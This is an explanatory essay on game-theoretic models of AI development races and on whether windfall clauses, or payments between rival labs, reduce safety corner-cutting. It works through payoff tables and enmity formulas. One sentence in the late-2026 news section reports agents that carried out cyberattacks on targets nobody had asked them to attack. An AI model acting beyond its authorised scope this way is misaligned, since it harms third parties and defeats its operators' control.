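# Pre-agreed sharing of AI gains as a brake on safety corner-cutting in development races

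## The proposal and the kinds of evidence for it

In a sharing pledge, rival developers of a technology commit, before anyone knows which of them will succeed first, that the winner will give up part of the gains. The best-known version for AI is the windfall clause, under which firms promise to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Its proponents have mostly defended it as a matter of fairness, arguing that if one company comes to earn a noticeable fraction of the world's income, people outside the company should get some of it.

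There is also a safety argument for agreeing in advance to share the gains from AI. Developers of advanced AI may be in a development race, a contest in which each developer can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. A developer that expects a share of the gains even if it loses has less to fear from losing, and so less reason to skip precautions. A simple numerical example with two firms can illustrate the argument and some of its weak points.

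### Two firms and a shortcut

Suppose two equally capable firms, Alder and Birch, are building the same powerful AI system. Whoever finishes first wins a prize worth 100, which stands for the profit, market position or power that comes with winning. Each firm either does its safety work in full or cuts it short. With full safety work, the winner's system has a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster; with the work cut short, the chance is 70 percent. Call this probability the safety level, $s$. If both firms make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one of them cuts its safety work, that firm finishes first three times out of four. A disaster leaves both with nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

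In a winner-take-all contest, the loser gets nothing. If both firms do their safety work in full, each can expect 45, which is half of 90 percent of 100. If only Alder cuts its safety work, it wins three times in four with a system that is safe 70 percent of the time, so it can expect 52.5. Birch has the same incentive to cut. If both cut, each can expect 35, but a firm that went back to full safety work alone would win only one time in four and expect 22.5. Both firms cutting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Yet both would be better off if they both did their safety work in full, because each could expect 45 and the chance of disaster would be 10 percent instead of 30.

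This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or misinformed. A disaster would also hurt many people who own no part of Alder or Birch, and neither firm includes their harm in its calculation. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the added danger that a developer ignores because others bear it.

Now let both firms promise in advance that the winner will hand the loser a fraction $S$ of the prize. If $q$ is a firm's chance of finishing first, the firm expects

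$$100 \times \left[\, q \, s_{\text{own}} (1-S) + (1-q)\, s_{\text{rival}}\, S \,\right]$$

The first term is what the firm keeps if it wins safely, and the second is what it receives if its rival wins safely. The table gives Alder's expected gain for three sizes of share.

| Loser's share | Both do full safety work | Only Alder cuts | Only Birch cuts | Both cut | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
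| 0 | 45 | 52.5 | 22.5 | 35 | Both cut |
| 30 percent | 45 | 43.5 | 31.5 | 35 | Both do full work, or both cut |
| 45 percent | 45 | 39 | 36 | 35 | Both do full work |

With a 30 percent share, Alder no longer gains by cutting corners against a careful Birch. Winning brings 70 and losing safely brings 30, so the prize spread (the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs) has fallen from 100 to 40. A higher chance of winning is therefore worth less, and no longer makes up for the higher chance of wrecking everything.

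In the middle row, however, Alder still does better by cutting if it expects Birch to cut (35 against 31.5). A 30 percent share removes the incentive to overtake a careful rival but not the incentive to keep up with a careless one, so the outcome depends on what the firms believe about each other. In this example, a share below 25 percent does not change either firm's best choice, and the share must exceed about 42 percent before full safety work is better whatever the rival does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pair of possible outcomes without any sharing, using a richer model where two firms adjust their speed from moment to moment. At intermediate levels of disaster risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria.

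Much of the theory of AI races uses a quantity called enmity, $e$, for how bad a rival's safe victory is for a developer. It runs from 0, as good as winning, to 1, as bad as a disaster. In the winner-take-all contest $e$ is 1, since Alder ends up with nothing whether Birch's system works or kills everyone, though a real firm's staff would presumably care about the difference. With the 30 percent share, losing safely is worth three sevenths of winning safely, so the effective enmity, which takes the promised share into account, is about 0.57. At 45 percent it is about 0.18.

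Enmity can have sources other than money. A government may fear a rival state's victory for reasons that no payment would resolve, and a founder may simply want to be the one who decides how the technology develops. Control is much harder to divide than profit, and a pledge that covers only profit reduces only the part of enmity that profit explains.

### Where the idea came from

The formal argument is slightly older than the pledge. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a race model through Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, teams choose their safety levels once and take fewer risks when enmity is lower. The model takes the level of enmity as given and includes no promise to share.

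Bostrom suggested the promise a year later, in his book *Superintelligence*. A firm could commit to sharing its profits with all of humanity once they passed a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. Any one firm was very unlikely to reach that ceiling, so signing would cost it almost nothing. The same chapter discussed how races erode safety, so he had both sharing and safety in mind from the start.

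The detailed proposal came in 2020 in *The Windfall Clause*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the same Oxford institute. It proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donate a significant amount of any extremely large profits from transformative AI. The main aim, stated in the report's subtitle, is to distribute the benefits of AI for the common good. The money would help people who lose their jobs to AI and ease the inequality that a single dominant firm might create. Signing would also let a firm show concretely that it means to serve the public. The proposal caps the donation at half of each additional dollar of profit, to leave firms some reason to keep innovating.

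The timing of the agreement matters for both fairness and safety. Firms are more willing to give up a distant and improbable fortune than money they already have, so the fairness aim is easier to achieve if they sign early. To improve safety, they must sign before they decide how much safety work to do. A winner that decides to share only afterwards may do a lot of good, but this won't have made any firm more careful unless its rivals had expected it to share.

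### A fair pledge can leave the race as it was

In a variant of the Alder and Birch example, the winner still gives away 45 percent of the prize, but to a global fund that neither firm cares about. The winner keeps 55 and the loser gets nothing. Each firm expects 24.75 if both do full safety work, while a firm that cuts corners against a careful rival expects 28.9. Both firms cut corners, just as they did with no pledge. Humanity receives 45 if nothing goes wrong, but the chance that something goes wrong is still 30 percent.

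The donation slows this race only if the firms value what the fund does, even when the rival is the one paying. With these numbers, each firm would have to value a donated dollar at no less than about 61 cents of its own money for full safety work by both to be an equilibrium. Some developers may value it that much, particularly those that began with a charitable mission. Somebody would have to establish whether they do, because the wording of a pledge cannot.

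An agreement can also reduce corner-cutting without sharing the gains with the public. If Alder and Birch each promise the other 45 percent of the prize, both do their safety work, but nobody outside the two firms receives any of the prize. Outsiders benefit only from the lower risk of disaster.

A further difficulty is that Bostrom's ceiling may hardly change what a firm expects to win. A clause that applies only above a trillion dollars a year is easy to sign because the firm expects never to pay, but two companies racing for tens of billions would face the same gap between winning and losing as before. This objection is weaker if developers already have enormous sums in mind, and there are signs that they do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a total addressable market of 30 trillion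 dollars. That figure is revenue the company might compete for, however, and its profit could be far smaller.

### The race in late 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), an essay calling on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons for this. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and in a recent incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and unilaterally. The limits on speed were to be collective, and Amodei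 wrote that some of that coordination would need government support to be legal. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back the tools that pacing would require. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents, and Karpf questioned whether the industry should be policing itself at all, given that Amodei, who proposed the plan, was currently winning the race.

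On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the reports from both. The Accord is voluntary, though the president called it "morally binding," and its text leaves open the possibility that the steps could become law. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier,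 Part 2*, credited the Accord with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators, then asked for legislation that would include speed limits.

Audits may well make it harder for a firm to skip safety work unnoticed. But in Gan's model the Accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Amodei's plan would restrain speed by agreement or by law, but it too would leave the prize with the winner. A sharing pledge would reduce how much of the prize the winner keeps, so it could complement both. It would leave much of the hazard externality in place, because a firm that expects a share of a rival's profits still ignores most of the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

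### What could show that sharing slows a race

Formal models come first because they make the claim precise. A model can show that sharing lowers risk if developers have certain payoffs and information, and it can identify the assumption that the result depends on, but it cannot show that OpenAI or Anthropic has those payoffs. Even a calibrated model has this limit. Gan takes several of his central inputs from another group's worked example and presents his numbers as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates of any lab's capabilities or the real risk of catastrophe.

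Experiments test the behavior assumed in models. Researchers can put people in Alder's position, pay them according to the result, and change only the size of the loser's share, so they know what caused any difference in choices. They can run the same game with simulated populations or with language models as the players. The drawback is that the stakes are tiny. In a laboratory "disaster", a participant loses some earnings, and a student deciding alone in an afternoon is a poor substitute for a company with investors and a board.

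Field data come from settings where the danger is physical and the money is large enough to matter. In sporting tournaments, the gap between first prize and the lower prizes varies from event to event, and the risks competitors take may vary with it. In some fisheries, regulators have replaced open competition for the catch with fixed shares, which changes what a crew gains by going out in bad weather. But a crew that sails into a storm mostly endangers itself, whereas an AI developer that cuts corners on safety endangers everyone. This difference could make developers respond more weakly or more strongly than fishermen do to similar incentives.

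Another kind of evidence is the record of actual pledges. A promised share can reassure a rival only if the rival expects to receive it, so it matters whether AI firms have made such promises, how specific the promises were, and what the firms did with them once the sums grew. There are few cases, and the decisive test has not happened, because no AI developer has yet earned a trillion dollars in a year and had to decide whether to hand over part of it.

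## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race model

Alder and Birch were equally capable, and each could only do its safety work in full or cut it short. Real developers differ in ability and can cut a little or a lot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with both features. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to that model. The clause changes the teams' choices only by lowering enmity, so the effect of a pledge depends on how strongly risk responds to enmity in the original model.

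### Capability, safety and score

In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $\mu$ and does not depend on the capabilities of the others. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score finishes first. From then on only the winner's safety level matters, and the payoffs to each team are

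$$\text{payoff} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its own AI works} \\ 1-e & \text{if a rival's AI works} \\ 0 & \text{if there is a disaster} \end{cases}$$

A team that drops all its precautions gains exactly one point, so $\mu$ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. At $\mu = 0.5$, the most capable possible team leads the least capable by only half a point, and the weaker team could overtake it by giving up a little more than half a point of safety. At $\mu = 2$, the most capable possible team could take every precaution and still beat a team with no capability and no precautions.

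Precautions slow a team down, but a team still wants some because the winner would also suffer from any disaster it caused. *Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that if precautions in the model only slowed teams down, nobody would take any, with or without competition. A team with no rivals would choose $s = 1$. All the risk in the model therefore comes from competition, and none from safety problems that a careful team could not solve.

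Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. They suggest that real teams might reach such an equilibrium gradually, with each slightly reducing its precautions in response to the others.

### When no team knows its capability

The simplest version assumes that teams know neither their rivals' capabilities nor their own. The authors thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time. Organizations knew what people and resources they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

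The teams are identical, so suppose they all choose the same safety level $s$. Each then wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its score rises by $\varepsilon$.

With two teams, cutting safety lets a team overtake a rival whose capability is up to $\varepsilon$ above its own. Capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length $\mu$, so the team's chance of winning rises by about $\varepsilon/\mu$. With more teams, there are more rivals to overtake, but the team must beat all of them. These two effects cancel, so the increase is still about $\varepsilon/\mu$.

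Each extra win replaces a rival's win. The team can expect $s$ if it wins and $(1-e)s$ if a rival wins, so each extra win adds $es$. The expected gain from the cut is therefore $\varepsilon \, es/\mu$.

The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by $\varepsilon$, for an expected loss of $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium the gain and the loss must be equal:

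$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

This holds when $\mu$ is below $en$, and the probability of disaster is then $1 - \mu/(en)$. When $\mu$ is at least $en$, teams take every precaution and the probability is zero. For two teams with $\mu = 0.5$ and full enmity, the safety level is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75 percent. Halving enmity doubles the safety level and cuts the risk to 50 percent, and halving it again cuts the risk to zero.

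### When each team knows only its own capability

With private information, a team can base its safety level on its own capability. In equilibrium, more capable teams have higher scores, so the most capable team always wins. A team with capability $c$ therefore wins with probability $(c/\mu)^{n-1}$.

The reasoning about a small cut is the same as before, with one complication. Stronger teams spend part of their advantage on safety, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do. If safety rises with capability at the rate $s'(c)$, a cut of $\varepsilon$ overtakes rivals who are up to $\varepsilon/(1-s'(c))$ more capable. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

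$$e(n-1)\,s(c) = c\,\bigl(1-s'(c)\bigr)$$

and the solution is a straight line through zero:

$$s(c) = \frac{c}{en-e+1}$$

with a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risks. They seldom win, so the danger they add seldom costs them anything, while a little extra score improves a poor chance considerably. There is some evidence that people behave this way: in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a race game showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option, although they could see where they stood relative to their opponent.

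To get the overall risk, one needs the winner's average capability. The largest of $n$ numbers spread evenly between 0 and $\mu$ is on average $n\mu/(n+1)$. Dividing this by $en-e+1$ gives the winner's average safety level, so the risk is

$$1 - \frac{n\mu}{(n+1)(en-e+1)} \quad \text{when } \mu < en-e+1$$

When $\mu$ is larger, teams with capability above $en-e+1$ are completely safe, and the risk falls to $(en-e+1)^n / \bigl((n+1)\mu^n\bigr)$.

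### When every team knows every capability

With public information, what matters is the capability gap between the two strongest teams, $\Delta$. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level $s_{\text{top}}$. The runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level just below $s_{\text{top}} - \Delta$, and that is roughly what it would then expect to receive. If it lets the leader win, it can expect $(1-e)s_{\text{top}}$. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

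$$s_{\text{top}} - \Delta \le (1-e)\,s_{\text{top}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s_{\text{top}} \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore chooses $\Delta/e$, or 1 if the gap is at least as large as $e$. It always wins, but a close runner-up makes it take more risks. Averaging over all possible gaps, Armstrong and colleagues obtain a risk of

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)} \quad \text{when } \mu < e$$

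and, when $\mu \ge e$, the same expression plus $(\mu-e)^{n+1}/\bigl(e(n+1)\mu^n\bigr)$. The additional term accounts for gaps large enough for the leader to be completely safe.

### How much lower enmity helps

The table uses these formulas to give the probability of disaster for two teams at $\mu = 0.5$.

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
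|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 70% | 19% |
| Just above 0 | 0% | 67% | Close to 0% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster in every column until the risk reaches zero, but by very different amounts. With public information, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 83 to 67 percent. If money were the only source of enmity, two firms could halve it by promising the loser a third of the prize, since losing safely would then be worth half as much as winning safely. The remaining risk is still very high, and enmity would have to fall to about 0.05 to bring it down to 10 percent.

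The same reduction in enmity lowers risk proportionally more when capability matters more. At $\mu = 2$, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 nearly halves the public-information risk, from 42 to 23 percent. Large capability gaps are common at this value of $\mu$, and with lower enmity, more of them are large enough for the leader to take every precaution.

Reducing enmity lowers the risk less when more teams are racing. With five teams at $\mu = 0.5$ and public information, the same reduction in enmity lowers the risk only from 92 to 83 percent. Five teams at enmity 0.5 face exactly the same risk as two teams at enmity 1, so a pledge that halved enmity would only offset the addition of three teams.

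### Why private information can leave a high risk

The middle column has an odd feature, which follows from the published formula although Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss it. As enmity approaches zero, $en-e+1$ approaches 1, and the risk approaches

$$1 - \frac{n\mu}{n+1} \quad \text{when } \mu < 1$$

For two teams at $\mu = 0.5$, this is 67 percent. The risk is still high even though the teams hardly care who wins, and nearly eliminating enmity has lowered it by only 17 percentage points.

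The reason is that weaker teams are less safe, so a stronger team still wants to beat them. Suppose enmity is almost zero and two teams have capabilities of 0.2 and 0.4. Their safety levels are then just below 0.2 and 0.4, so both scores are just above zero. The stronger team would be happy to see a safe rival win. But if it raised its safety level to 0.6, its score would fall to $-0.2$ and the weaker team would win with an AI that has only a 20 percent chance of working, so the stronger team does better to stay just below 0.4 and win.

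The weaker team reasons the same way about teams weaker still, since it does not know how capable its opponent is. A team with negligible capability practically never wins, so it loses almost nothing by adding danger, and even slight enmity is enough to make it drop its precautions. Every stronger team then has to stay ahead of a less careful one. If enmity were exactly zero, no team would have a reason to drop its precautions first, and full safety by everyone would also be an equilibrium.

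This result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to the two-team model. In their version, a team with score $k_1$ beats a team with score $k_2$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp(m k_1)}{\exp(m k_1)+\exp(m k_2)}$$

where $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. At $m = 0$ the winner is a coin toss, and as $m$ grows the race approaches the 2013 model.

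When luck affects the race, even the weakest team has some chance of winning, so it has something to lose by being careless. If everyone else is fully safe, cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by at most a fraction $m\varepsilon$ of its original value, and each additional win is worth only $e$. The expected loss from the cut is $\varepsilon$ times the chance of winning. No cut, small or large, therefore benefits the team if $e$ is at most $1/m$. At $m = 10$, where a lead of a tenth of a point wins about 73 percent of the time, two teams with an enmity of $e = 0.1$ would both take every precaution. Without luck, the same teams at $\mu = 0.5$ would face a 70 percent chance of disaster.

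This is also a deduction from the equations, not a result that Emery-Xu and colleagues highlight. It suggests that the designer of a pledge should worry about the risk that persists under private information mainly in races where a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

### More teams and more information

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in two of the three versions, unless the risk is already zero. If nobody knows any capabilities, each added team makes the others less likely to win, so they lose less by being careless. With public information, adding teams tends to bring the two strongest closer in capability, because the average gap between them is $\mu/(n+1)$.

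With private information, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. At enmity 0.5 and $\mu = 0.5$, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 78 to 86 percent. At $\mu = 5$, it lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues write that more teams certainly make matters worse when capability counts for little, but by their formula, five teams are safer than two at $\mu = 0.5$ if enmity is below about 0.09.

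Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman recommend encouraging groups to merge. They also suggest building trust, sharing technologies and agreeing on common aims, which could all lower enmity without payment.

Their most surprising finding is that information can make the race more dangerous. The race is at least as dangerous when teams know something about capabilities as when they know nothing, not even their own capability. When each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of $\mu/(en-e+1)$, which is never higher than the $\mu/(en)$ that every team chooses in ignorance, and less capable teams choose lower levels. Learning its own capability therefore never makes a team more careful, and it makes weak teams less careful.

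Letting teams know about their rivals as well as themselves can raise or lower the risk, depending on $\mu$ and the level of enmity. For two teams at full enmity and $\mu = 10$, the risk is about 1.3 percent with private information and 9.7 percent with public information. With private information, the race is dangerous only if every team is weak, which seldom happens when $\mu$ is large, but with public information it is dangerous whenever the two best teams are close, however strong they are. The table shows that private information is riskier when $\mu$ and enmity are both low.

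Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are safer when teams' capabilities are public than when they are hidden, except in highly decisive races. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close cut their precautions sharply. They illustrate the second case with the launch of Sputnik in 1957, after which the US government revived a satellite program it had treated as a low priority. Their example of the danger of hidden capabilities is the missile race of the same period. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the US built up its arsenal quickly. By 1961 the US had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviets had four.

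These cases fit the model loosely. In both, a government sped up when it thought a rival was ahead or close, but building more missiles is not the same as skipping safety work on them.

### Time, spending and extreme hostility

Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they cannot react to one another, and the finding about information depends partly on this. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from continuing, the race ends by a definite point. If the news travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Information makes restraint possible in this model because a firm that stops can expect its rival to notice and follow.

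Fudenberg and Koh, who model firms that can slow down and speed up again, likewise find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their latest capabilities for a while before deployment, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. So the 2013 result is a poor reason for AI companies to keep their progress secret, particularly if they are also trying to reach an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

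The model also leaves out money. Each team's capability is fixed, and a team cannot hire more safety researchers without becoming slower in some other way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In this newer model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but the size of the market determines whether they raise or lower the risk of disaster once it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts spending from safety to speed, which is consistent with the older model's result that crowded races can be more dangerous.

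Safety work may also make a product better, so it does not always slow a developer down. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage raised this possibility in a comment reproduced in *Superintelligence 28*, and judged the model probably too simple to fit reality well. In the version of the paper published in the journal *AI and Society*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) said its usefulness for safe development depended on the results persisting "in more realistic models and analysis."

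The model caps enmity at 1, which leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. If the model's reasoning is extended to such teams, the result depends on what the teams know. If nobody knows any capabilities, the formula $s = \mu/(en)$ still holds, and the risk for two teams at $\mu = 0.5$ rises from 75 percent at an enmity of 1 to 83 percent at 1.5.

With public information, the risk stops rising once enmity reaches 1, because the runner-up has already dropped all its precautions. The leader can keep a safety level of about $\Delta$ however high its rival's enmity is. A payment that lowered a hostile government's enmity from 1.5 to 1.1 would therefore not change the risk.

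## The race model with a windfall pledge added

Bova and colleagues change only what the teams in the 2013 race receive at the end. They describe a pledge with two numbers. The pledged share, $\tau$, is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives to agreed causes. The donation enmity, $d$, is how much less a team values donated money than money it keeps, on a scale from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). At $d = 0.25$, a team values a donated dollar at 75 cents, whether it or its rival made the donation.

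Donation enmity depends partly on who chooses the causes. A firm may feel differently about a pledge that funds only highly effective charities than about one that gives every signatory an equal say. The designer of a pledge therefore has some influence over $d$, probably more than they have over how much the firms dislike losing to each other.

### How the pledge changes the payoffs

If a firm's own AI works, the firm keeps $1-\tau$ of the prize and values the donated part at $\tau(1-d)$. If a rival's AI works, it values the donated part just as much, and enmity applies only to what the rival keeps. The payoffs are

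$$\text{payoff} = \begin{cases} (1-\tau) + \tau(1-d) = 1-\tau d & \text{if its own AI works} \\ (1-\tau)(1-e) + \tau(1-d) & \text{if a rival's AI works} \\ 0 & \text{if there is a disaster} \end{cases}$$

The second line equals $(1-\tau d)(1-e')$, where

$$e' = e \times \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}$$

is the effective enmity. The pledge therefore has two effects. The prize is worth only $1-\tau d$ of its old value, and enmity shrinks by the factor $(1-\tau)/(1-\tau d)$.

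The pledge affects how much safety work the firms do only by lowering enmity. With public information, the runner-up decides whether to overtake a leader whose safety level is $s_{\text{top}}$. Overtaking brings at most $(1-\tau d)(s_{\text{top}}-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is their capability gap, and letting the leader win brings $(1-\tau d)(1-e')s_{\text{top}}$. The factor $1-\tau d$ cancels, so the leader's safety level is $\Delta/e'$, up to a maximum of 1. This is the same rule as without the pledge, but with lower enmity.

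The cancellation works because a disaster is worth exactly zero with or without the pledge. The disaster could be extinction or, as Bova and colleagues mention, an accident that leads to a complete ban on the technology, which would also wipe out the prize for everyone. But if safety work cost money as well as time, a firm might spend less on it when the prize was smaller, and the first effect would matter too.

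When $d = 1$, the enmity factor is 1 and the pledge changes nothing, as with the global fund that neither Alder nor Birch cared about. When $d = 0$, the factor is $1-\tau$. A pledge of the entire prize removes all enmity for any $d$ below 1, because the winner then keeps nothing for its rivals to resent. Assuming that the winner keeps nothing is generous, since control is harder to give away than profit.

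This analysis applies even if a firm thinks a windfall is unlikely. If the firm gives the whole race a one percent chance of happening, it multiplies the expected payoffs with and without the pledge by the same one percent, which doesn't change which is larger. However, Bova and colleagues assume that a firm cannot reach windfall profits without risking a disaster.

### A worked case

The main example in their paper has two firms, $\mu = 2$ and $e = 0.5$, and the firms learn each other's capabilities before choosing their safety levels. The authors picked these values because they make the race neither especially safe nor especially dangerous. With two firms and $\mu$ at least as large as enmity, the formula for the risk of disaster simplifies to

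$$\frac{e}{\mu} - \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{e}{\mu}\right)^2$$

which gives about 23 percent without a pledge.

Suppose both firms pledge half the prize ($\tau = 0.5$) and each has a donation enmity of 0.25. Winning safely is then worth $1 - 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.875$. Enmity is multiplied by $0.5/0.875$, or about 0.57, which lowers it from 0.5 to an effective value of about 0.29. The leader now takes every precaution if it is at least 0.29 ahead, instead of 0.5. Leads of at least 0.29 occur in 73 percent of races, while leads of at least 0.5 occur in 56 percent. The risk of disaster falls to about 14 percent.

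A firm that doesn't yet know whether it will be the stronger one can also expect to gain from the pledge. Without the pledge, a safe outcome is worth 1 if the firm wins and 0.5 if it loses, or 0.75 on average. The chance of a safe outcome is about 77 percent, so the firm's expected payoff is 0.58. With the pledge, winning safely is worth 0.875 and losing safely 0.625. The average is still 0.75, but a safe outcome is more likely, so the expected payoff rises to 0.65.

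With the numbers in this example, the donation happens to cost the firms nothing on average, so their whole gain comes from the lower risk. Before the race, a firm values a dollar that stays with the winner at 75 cents on average, because it has an even chance of winning and values a dollar in its rival's hands at 50 cents. It also values a donated dollar at 75 cents. At a higher donation enmity, the donation has a cost that the added safety must outweigh. The table shows both cases.

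| Pledged share | Risk, $d = 0.25$ | Expected payoff, $d = 0.25$ | Risk, $d = 0.4$ | Expected payoff, $d = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.9% | 0.578 | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| 25 percent | 18.7% | 0.610 | 19.4% | 0.574 |
| 50 percent | 13.6% | 0.648 | 14.8% | 0.575 |
| 75 percent | 7.5% | 0.694 | 8.7% | 0.582 |
| 100 percent | 0% | 0.750 | 0% | 0.600 |

At $d = 0.4$, firms lose slightly from pledging a quarter or half of the prize but gain from pledging three quarters or all of it. Each additional quarter pledged costs them the same amount in donations but lowers effective enmity by more than the last (0.08, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.18). This is why Bova and colleagues find, counterintuitively, that the strongest pledge is the most likely to make firms better off.

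The model's best results fall outside GovAI's original proposal, which capped the pledge at one half. Under that cap, a pledge can at most halve enmity, even if everyone values donations as much as money. Halving enmity would leave a risk of about 12 percent in the main case. The proposal also exempts profit below a threshold, so the pledged share of the whole prize would be less than half.

The benefit also depends on what the firms know. If neither knew any capabilities, even its own, these two firms would take every precaution without a pledge. If each knew only its own (private information), the half pledge with $d = 0.25$ would lower the risk from 19 to 14 percent. Even a 99 percent pledge, which almost eliminates enmity, would leave a risk of about 8 percent. This leftover risk is much larger when capability counts for less. At $\mu = 0.5$, the half pledge reduces the risk from 67 to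 46 percent with public information, but only from 78 to 74 percent with private information.

Luck makes the pledge more effective. In the main case of the version of the race by Emery-Xu and colleagues, everyone choosing full safety is an equilibrium at a decisiveness of up to 3.5 with the half pledge, compared with 2 without it.

### Paying the rival directly

If the winner pays a fraction $S$ of the prize to its rival instead of to good causes, and enmity starts at 1, winning safely is worth $1-S$ and losing safely is worth $S$. The effective enmity is

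$$1 - \frac{S}{1-S} = \frac{1-2S}{1-S}$$

A direct payment lowers enmity more per dollar than a donation. Each dollar paid moves from the winner to the loser, so it narrows the prize spread by two dollars. A donated dollar also comes out of what the winner keeps, but both firms value the good it does equally, so the spread narrows by only one. Paying the rival a third of the prize halves an enmity of 1. Halving it by donation would take half the prize at $d = 0$, 57 percent at $d = 0.25$ and 80 percent at $d = 0.75$.

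In the Alder and Birch example, the break-even share for the loser (25 percent) and the break-even donation (45 percent, valued at 61 cents on the dollar) both reduce effective enmity to two thirds.

In the main case, enmity starts at 0.5, so each firm already gets something from a rival's success. If each values a dollar in its rival's hands at 50 cents, paying the rival a quarter of the prize makes winning safely worth 0.875 and losing safely worth 0.625. These are the same payoffs as in the worked case, where the firms gave away half. The firms would be equally careful either way, but the public would receive half the prize in the worked case and nothing if the winner paid its rival.

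Effective enmity reaches zero at $S = 0.5$, when it makes no financial difference who wins. Above that, a firm would rather lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same turning point in a model where firms choose when to deploy. An equal split removes the incentive to deploy early just to beat a rival. The paper calls this a windfall clause, although GovAI's clause would pay good causes rather than the loser.

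### When firms gain by signing

Bova and colleagues distinguish an early pledge, which firms choose before they know anyone's capability, from a late pledge, which they choose when all capabilities are public. Either pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so each firm compares everyone joining with no one joining.

An early pledge can guarantee full safety only if it covers the whole prize, since the firms don't know how close the race will be. Under such a pledge, a disaster never happens and every firm receives $1-d$, whoever wins. A firm therefore gains from signing if $1-d$ is more than it could expect from the race without a pledge. The highest acceptable donation enmity is

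$$d^* = 1 - (\text{expected payoff without a pledge})$$

In the main case this is $1 - 0.58 = 0.42$, so firms gain if they value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. About 0.25 of this limit has nothing to do with safety, because a dollar that stays with the winner is worth only 75 cents on average to a firm that doesn't know whether it will win. Such a firm would accept a donation enmity of up to 0.25 even in a race with no danger. The remaining 0.17 is what the firms would give up to avoid a 23 percent chance of disaster.

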